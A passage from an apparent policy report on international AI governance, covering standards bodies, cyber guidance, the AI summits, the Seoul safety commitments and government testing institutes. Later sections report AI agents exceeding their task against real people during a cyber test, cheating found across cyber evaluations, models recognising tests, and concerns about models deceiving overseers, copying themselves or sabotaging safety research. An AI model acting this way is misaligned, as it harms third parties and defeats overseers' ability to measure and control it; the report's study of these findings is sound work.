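| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote per country | Up to three years | Managing AI risks inside an organisation |
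| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, with companies taking part in the drafting | About two months for final approval on the fast track, after a drafting period of varying length | Ways of testing and comparing AI systems |
| CEN-CENELEC, Europe's joint AI committee | National bodies from 34 European countries, with votes weighted by population | About three years, often longer for AI | Risk management and cyber security under the EU's AI Act |

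Three years is a long time at the pace of progress the Panel describes. Standards bodies partly avoid this problem by describing how an organisation should manage risk, because risk management methods change more slowly than the risks.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known example. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses the risks, acts on them and reviews the results, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. The certificate covers the management process, not the safety of any particular model. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. This did not prevent the four cases of unauthorised access described above, though a sound process may have helped the company find and disclose them.

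The ITU is a UN agency, so nearly every government has a seat. That makes it attractive to countries with little influence in company-led bodies. Its fast track suits technical texts that nobody disputes. When a text affects regulation, governments decide, and a single objection at the final meeting can block it. Tanner and colleagues report that a workshop at the ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026 built on the benchmarking work of Study Group 21, one of the ITU's standards groups. Common benchmarks could make test results from different countries easier to compare, but they do not give the ITU access to unreleased models.

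Some other standards bodies have done work closer to frontier AI. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published security requirements for AI models and systems in 2025, based largely on a British government code. In the United States, INCITS, a committee for information technology standards, has a project on managing the unique risks of frontier AI, which Meserole's testimony cites. INCITS also helps prepare American positions for joint ISO and IEC work, so a text that succeeds there could later reach SC 42, where China would have a vote on it.

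### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO and ITU standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Developers may use another method, but they must show that it is good enough, so most will probably find it easier to follow the standard.

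This method makes the law depend on the standards being ready. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for delaying the high-risk rules. The EU has since deferred those rules by 16 months. The request also left a security gap because it covered high-risk uses but not the most capable general-purpose models. The EU has relied on a code of practice for those models until suitable standards exist.

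American law can refer to standards too. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework that describes how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. FMF guidance could therefore acquire some legal weight in California.

Contracts can have a similar effect without a new law. A bank in Brazil can require its AI supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and cancel the contract if the supplier loses the certificate. World Trade Organization rules also spread standards, because members should generally base technical regulations on relevant international ones. A standard from SC 42 may therefore end up in the law of a country that took little part in its drafting.

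SC 42 has a political advantage over the G7 because American and Chinese experts already work on the same texts and neither country has a veto. It could lead on standards and help make test methods comparable. It is poorly suited to urgent warnings because drafts circulate among dozens of countries and take years to finish. Governments also have to decide which standards to put into law and who checks compliance, since a standard for protecting model weights would do little against theft if no inspector could enter the data centre.

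### Joint guidance from cyber agencies

National cyber agencies can move faster because a few of them can agree on a text without a formal vote. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from 16 other countries joined them: Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. China and India did not take part.

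The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and daily operation. They advise developers to consider likely attacks before building anything, check their suppliers' security, protect the model and its data, and test the system before release. After release, developers should watch for unusual behaviour and share what they learn. Much of this is ordinary computer security applied to AI, which is sensible because someone who wants to steal a model may find it easier to use an employee's password than a new attack on the model itself.

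Later guidance came from smaller groups and went into more detail. In April 2024 agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations to isolate the storage that holds model weights and tightly restrict access to it. These five countries, known as the Five Eyes, have shared intelligence for decades. In December 2025 German and Dutch agencies joined them in publishing principles for using AI in the systems that control power stations, factories and other physical equipment.

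All of this is soft law, and the agencies do not publish which companies follow it. It can still lead to a formal standard, as the NCSC's work did when it informed the British code behind the ETSI requirements, which became a European standard within a few years.

### Warnings in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

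The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. That is encouraging for a large bank with a security team, but Meserole's testimony is less reassuring about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which often have weak defences. Skilled attackers may once have ignored them as not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort needed. These operators need people and money to apply the advice, and a cyber agency usually cannot provide enough of either.

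A warning system also has to prevent needless alarm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials and companies at the White House meeting of 3 December repeated the government's assessment that cryptographic discoveries announced by AI companies did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Many other governments depend on the same encryption, so they need a way to check such an assessment with people they trust.

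In the United States, a June 2026 executive order gave CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) leading roles, alongside the Treasury, in a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to help companies and infrastructure operators work together to find and fix software flaws. Since other countries run much of the same software, the clearinghouse would be far more useful with counterparts abroad.

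Among existing bodies, cyber agencies are the best equipped to warn of AI-assisted attacks and coordinate the technical response. They have secure communications, staff who handle incidents every day and experience in keeping secrets. But their expertise does not extend to biological threats, and some have a conflict of interest. The NSA and Britain's GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, collect foreign intelligence, and a flaw that endangers hospitals may also be useful for spying. Companies and foreign governments may hesitate to report a flaw to an agency that could exploit it.

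Governments can reduce that problem with clear rules on when an agency must disclose a flaw, and they can require companies to report serious incidents. They also have to decide which countries to include. The NCSC and CISA can contact the Australian or Japanese government through existing channels, but a regular line to the Chinese government for AI emergencies would need approval from political leaders on both sides.

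## From November 2023: the AI summits

The United States and China first endorsed a common text on the dangers of frontier AI in November 2023, at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and the next will be in Geneva. About three times as many governments signed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, but by then security was a much lower priority.

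### Bletchley Park: a shared diagnosis

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union attended the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Besides the two AI powers, the United States and China, they included India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they agreed that the most advanced AI poses particular risks, both from deliberate misuse and from problems of control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The text does not mention model theft or military use.

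The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop their own policies in response, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024. They also agreed that their approaches might differ, so each could classify risks in its own way. The declaration only encourages companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

The UK government (2023) called the Bletchley Declaration a "world-first agreement", and many people outside government also saw it as a breakthrough. The G7 was working on frontier AI without China, while the G20 included China but had only general principles. At Bletchley, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, accepted the same description of the dangers, including loss of control. Signing committed them to little, because they did not agree on how to address those dangers. But the declaration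 gave later negotiators a text to start from, and other countries could still join it, as New Zealand did in October 2024.

A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists a new British AI Safety Institute and a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the summit's practical results. Four major developers also agreed to let governments test their models before release, though no text bound them to a date. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

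### Seoul: thresholds and a promise to stop

Security was still central at the second summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom held on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), ministers recognised that a frontier model might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself, and committed to work with companies on safeguards. The leaders also took steps towards a network of government safety institutes.

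China's position had already become less clear. Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and joined the discussions on safety. But the leaders' text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), came from only ten countries and the European Union, and China was not one of them.

Unlike the leaders' declaration, the other main document, a set of company pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had a Chinese signatory, Zhipu AI. The other 15 initial signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI.

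*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, contains the full text of the eight commitments. A company should assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It should set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company should not develop or deploy the model.

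For example, if a company decides that no model may give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, and testers find that a new model does, the company has to add safeguards and show that they work, or else withhold the model. The other commitments cover internal responsibilities, public reporting, sharing more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as the company's home government, and investing in the protection of unreleased model weights.

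The commitments are much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons. They had until the next summit, in France, to publish a safety framework showing how they would meet the commitments. The text assigned nobody to collect the frameworks or decide whether they were good enough.

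### What the companies published

Four more companies signed after Seoul, which brought the total to 20. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The number was the same in December. METR also keeps a running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which sorts the signatories as follows:

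| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Had not published a framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

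*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, so it finds that eight of the 20 signatories broke their promise. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and five companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Two well-known Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed.

The published frameworks vary a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so most could improve considerably without developing new practices.

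Some of the gaps concern the core of the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. None had a proper process for finding unidentified kinds of risk. Measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Most companies said only that they "may consider" significant steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who would decide.

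These scores need careful interpretation. The benchmark is demanding, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also judged companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The team's organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published the reasoning behind every score, so others can check the result.

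Companies may also fail to do what their documents say. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them. An earlier draft of its framework contained specific thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber abilities, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer included them. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own rules, and argues for outside reviews. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission such reviews.

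In 2026 the largest companies moved away from the most important promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, but seven outside experts did the grading, and they gave no company more than a B- for its safety framework. Two years after Seoul, the index still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) publish full frameworks.

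The Seoul text has no exception for competitors. It allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, so a company could argue that it has kept its word, and nobody has the authority to decide whether it has. But the companies have a point about competition, because a developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose its position without making the world much safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support a slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, this would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. None of the three has said what would trigger or end the slowdown or pause. Only governments could arrange a coordinated stop of this kind, and they have not tried to do so at the summits.

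Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warns that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Parts of a replacement exist in the EU and California. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The Seoul commitments helped make such frameworks normal, which may be their most lasting effect. However, fining a company for violating its own framework also gives it a reason to write a vague one.

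### Paris: two refusals

France named the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The closing declaration called for AI that is inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. Safety, the subject of the first summit, was now one of five goals. Dozens of countries signed, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

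The two governments had different reasons. Vice President JD Vance argued that regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and said that partnerships with authoritarian regimes never pay off in the long term, which Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* interpreted as aimed at China. The British prime minister did not attend, and his government at first did not explain its decision. A government spokesperson then said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, the subject that Bletchley had put first.

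In the 15 months since Bletchley, the United States had gained a new administration that saw AI mainly as a race, and competition had sharpened after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* links such models to the widening divisions over governance. President Macron, the host, also used the summit to promote French innovation. A commentary in The Straits Times reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the summit had turned from risk to "commercial opportunities". The commentary mainly blames American pressure for pushing safety into side discussions. But France set the tone of the summit, and a host that cared more about security could at least have kept it on the main programme.

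Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". It was also the deadline for the Seoul frameworks, and with leaders and executives present, it would have been a good place to ask companies for the frameworks that were still missing.

### New Delhi: more signatures, fewer commitments

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in the global South. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that it drew hundreds of thousands of participants and representatives of more than 100 countries, and describes a decisive shift in focus from the hazards of AI to spreading its benefits. The shift suited the many governments whose first concern is access to AI.

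At first, 86 countries and two international organisations signed the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint (2026) lists China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom among them, so Washington and London had returned to the signatories. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The text was easy to accept because it consists of voluntary principles under seven headings (CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026) and stresses respect for national sovereignty. It calls secure and robust AI a foundation for trust, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports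 that the week was much stronger on investment.

Frontier risk did come up at events around the summit, but nothing said there bound the governments that signed the declaration. Digital Watch reports on a panel organised by AI Safety Connect, a group that meets at each summit and at the UN General Assembly because it considers one meeting a year too slow. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI rules to the distance aircraft must keep on a runway, which authorities set only after long research and simulation. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted the leading laboratories to slow down.

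### Geneva: the plans for 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. President Guy Parmelin announced it in New Delhi with a focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The official plan of August 2026 is broader. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are using AI for prosperity and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe (*Geneva AI Summit 2027*, Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026). International law is not a listed priority, although the organisers have left room for new subjects.

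The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to shape the summit and recruit participants. Her appointment is promising for anyone who wants a lasting institution, because CERN has kept many governments working together for decades. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti said in July that Switzerland also wants developing countries to participate fully and governance to work in practice (*Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, La Télé, 2026). Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in a series of preparatory events. The plans published so far do not mention the Seoul commitments.

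### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments requested at Bletchley has kept closer to the original purpose than the summits have. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 writers under Bengio drafts the text, and outside specialists review the early chapters. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel.

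Governments take part through this panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated a representative. The panel members give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to change. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The writers can therefore work faster and report unwelcome findings without government approval. The disadvantage is that no government has to accept the result, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

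The second edition is narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN's Panel, and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI. These include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, as well as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Military use has no chapter of its own. Like the Panel, the edition warns that models may recognise when they are being tested. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

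China nominated a member of the panel, but the United States is not on the list, although the first edition named the US Commerce Department. According to Bengio, American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version, and it is unclear whether they disliked the content or were withdrawing from international projects in general. American researchers still helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. No Chinese company reviewed it, although two senior advisers come from Tsinghua University in Beijing. However, the lack of US endorsement may make it harder for ministers in other countries to use the report in talks with Washington.

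The report also depends heavily on Britain. The British government commissioned it (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. If a future British government lost interest, the report would need another sponsor. Speed is a smaller problem, since the team published two interim updates between editions when the technology moved faster than expected.

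### What the series can and cannot lead

The summits can bring people together quickly because a host needs no treaty or vote to invite the American and Chinese governments and the companies that build the models. Within seven months, which a treaty body might have spent agreeing on an agenda, the first two summits produced a common text on frontier risk, a scientific report, the first safety institute and a pledge by companies from several continents.

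The summits have since become less frequent. The second came six months after the first, the third nine months after that, and the fourth a year later. The Geneva summit will take place 16 months after the one in New Delhi.

The flexibility also makes it easy to drop unfinished work. The Seoul summit gave companies a deadline, but the next host had other interests. The series has no secretariat to remind hosts or companies, so nonprofits such as METR and SaferAI have done the checking, without any power to demand an answer. Each new summit also depends on a government volunteering to host. The Swiss government offered to host the 2027 summit only in January 2026, a month before the decision in New Delhi (*AI Summit 2027*, Swiss Federal Council, 2026). It will cover the costs from its own budget and outside contributions. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts them at nearly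 six million francs, which many countries could afford less easily than a rich one. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, so the series should continue for a while, but its future focus is unknown.

The series also has no fixed membership. This helped at Bletchley, where the host could simply invite China. But it also lets a government attend, decline to sign and return a year later without losing anything, as the United States did. The New Delhi text was general enough to attract 91 signatories, but the summit still lacked universal membership and political legitimacy, which the Center on International Cooperation considers the UN's main advantage in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

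Access to leaders and executives used to set the AI summits apart. But Tanner and colleagues describe how, in the summer of 2026, the G7, the UN and the ITU all held major meetings on AI within about six weeks, while China prepared its own in Shanghai. The heads of the leading American AI companies attended the G7 meeting in Évian. Ministers with limited time may therefore question what another summit would add.

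The summits have been most useful when they started work and handed it to people who continue it all year, such as the report's writers or the safety institutes' staff. Summits are not suited to handling urgent warnings or secret test results, and they could not verify that limits are being kept. No permanent group took over the Seoul commitments. Switzerland could use the Geneva summit to ask all 20 signatories what they have done since 2024 and to assign the follow-up to a permanent body. The OECD is an obvious candidate because it already publishes companies' answers on how they manage risk, though it would need a mandate to judge them.

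## From 2024: the network of government safety institutes

The first two AI summits left much of the technical work to safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States set theirs up around the time of the Bletchley summit, and several other governments followed in 2024.

An institute usually starts from a possible harm, such as a model helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Its testers experiment with prompts and tools to get the best performance out of the model, as an attacker would, a practice called elicitation. Some tests are lists of questions with known answers. In others, an AI agent tries to break into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, while the testers record how far it gets. Testers also attack the model's safeguards to see how hard they are to get past. By May 2024 the British institute had tested leading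 models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities and employed more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

Most institutes have no regulatory powers. They can warn that a model is dangerous, but the company still decides whether to release it.

### Ten members and a new name

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and looked like possible members, but in September the United States named Kenya as the last of the initial ten. The others are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members first met in San Francisco that November, and membership was unchanged in July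 2026.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the new name as a renewed focus on the science of testing, which has to keep pace with the technology. It also presents public trust as a condition for wider use of AI. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, place the renaming in a series of similar decisions.

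Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government wanted the name to reflect serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and it ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented as a turn away from regulation. The British institute continued its older work under the new name. In 2026 it was still studying loss of control, for example by testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

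Neither the announcement of the new name nor the network's reports on its 2026 work mention a common budget. Before the network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo recommended joint funding in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, partly to pay for a secretariat and help members with fewer resources. They described the network as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The network now has a coordinator, which gives it somewhat more structure, but each member's government still determines what its institute can afford.

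### Three joint tests

The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first year or so, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could produce comparable results.

| Exercise | Testers | Models | Tasks and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, and ability in several languages |
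| February 2025 | All members except the United States, led by Singapore | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu |
| July 2025 | The same nine; Singapore led on data leaks and fraud, the United Kingdom on cyber security | A mix of open-weight and closed models | Tasks for AI agents, taken from public benchmarks |

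The first exercise was a pilot. Two teams can get different scores even when they test the same model with the same questions. One may let the model answer once while the other takes the best of five attempts, or one may mark a half-right answer as correct while the other doesn't. Unless both teams record these choices, a government reading both reports can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or from the testers.

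The main difficulty in the second exercise was grading. The testers used both an AI model and human reviewers to judge whether each answer was safe, and the AI judge's reliability varied. It could, for example, misjudge an answer that opens with a polite refusal and then gives the requested instructions anyway. The strength of the models' safeguards also varied between languages and kinds of harm. The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture, that testers should check the AI judge's instructions before relying on it, and that human reviewers need clearer guidelines.

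Agents are harder to compare because they take many steps and use tools, so the third exercise focused more on method than on scores. Testers usually limit the computing power an agent may use on a task, and later work by the AI Security Institute shows that this limit can greatly affect results. When the institute raised it, the agents solved harder tasks and the apparent pace of AI progress changed. An institute with little computing power could therefore report in good faith that a dangerous model is harmless.

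The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that the network's members had agreed on by February 2026. They agreed, for example, that testers should state the purpose of a test before designing it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and give a measure of uncertainty. They had not agreed on how much information to publish about dangerous abilities, or on how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

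The network completed its first best-practice guidance at its Seoul meeting in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings used to generate answers, scoring and the records testers should keep. It is also meant for independent testing organisations, and complements guidance from the US standards agency, NIST. The members plan to address AI agents next.

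These results are useful, but they give little indication of how the network would handle an unreleased frontier model. Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises, so the testers did not need a company's permission or have to protect its secrets. Britain and the United States did the more sensitive work as a pair. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and by the end of that year they had examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

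### What a strong institute can find out

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

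The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing power. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team to respond, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also disabled the cyber safeguards on all three models it tested. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. It is better evidence of the speed of progress, since no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

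This finding required outside help as well as skilled testers. The institute consulted the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, when developing its harder ranges, and it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models without their usual safeguards. The NCSC then used the result to advise organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Probably few other members of the network could have done all of this alone.

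Testing at this level carries risks. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. It had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to go beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests before resuming most of its work around the start of October. Its openness is a good example for other institutes, but the episode suggests that a government should not start testing dangerous abilities just to qualify for a seat in the network.

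Models can also distort the results. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the record of what the model did as well as its score, and the smaller institutes have the least staff time for this.

### Who sees a model before release

Pre-release testing mostly depends on voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presents these as an expansion of CAISI's work with American laboratories.

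The terms allow CAISI to test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions give testers an idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights. The British institute has its own voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. By contrast, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require access to a general-purpose model.

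Less than a month after the May agreements, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigned the design of a new testing scheme to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST and therefore CAISI, has only a consulting role. The order's May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

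The scheme has several steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber security and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, with the protection of critical infrastructure in mind.

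The period was a compromise between the rejected draft's maximum of 90 days and the 14 days that some in the industry wanted. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

In practice, companies may have less choice than this suggests. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) writes that later in June the administration used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and that OpenAI had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners that officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain the standards it was using.

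The agencies finished the framework around the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gao reports that officials told companies the scheme would not cover open-weight models for now.

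There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which knows how real attackers operate and is used to keeping secrets. But the order defines a covered model only by its cyber abilities. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never reach the threshold, and the government would then have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to examine it.

### Sharing results abroad

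The June order lets the agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers but does not mention foreign governments. Because the tests are classified, an institute in Tokyo or Paris can't repeat them and may not even learn that a model crossed the threshold. If the NSA found that a new model could disable hospital networks, Kenya's government would have no right to hear about it through the institute network, though Kenya is a founding member.

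Some of this secrecy would exist under any administration. Adan and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might refuse voluntary tests if they expected an institute to share the results, and that governments would hesitate to share findings with implications for national security. They suggested keeping the most sensitive methods among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. That would favour Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, all members of the Five Eyes. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU would depend on what those four chose to tell them.

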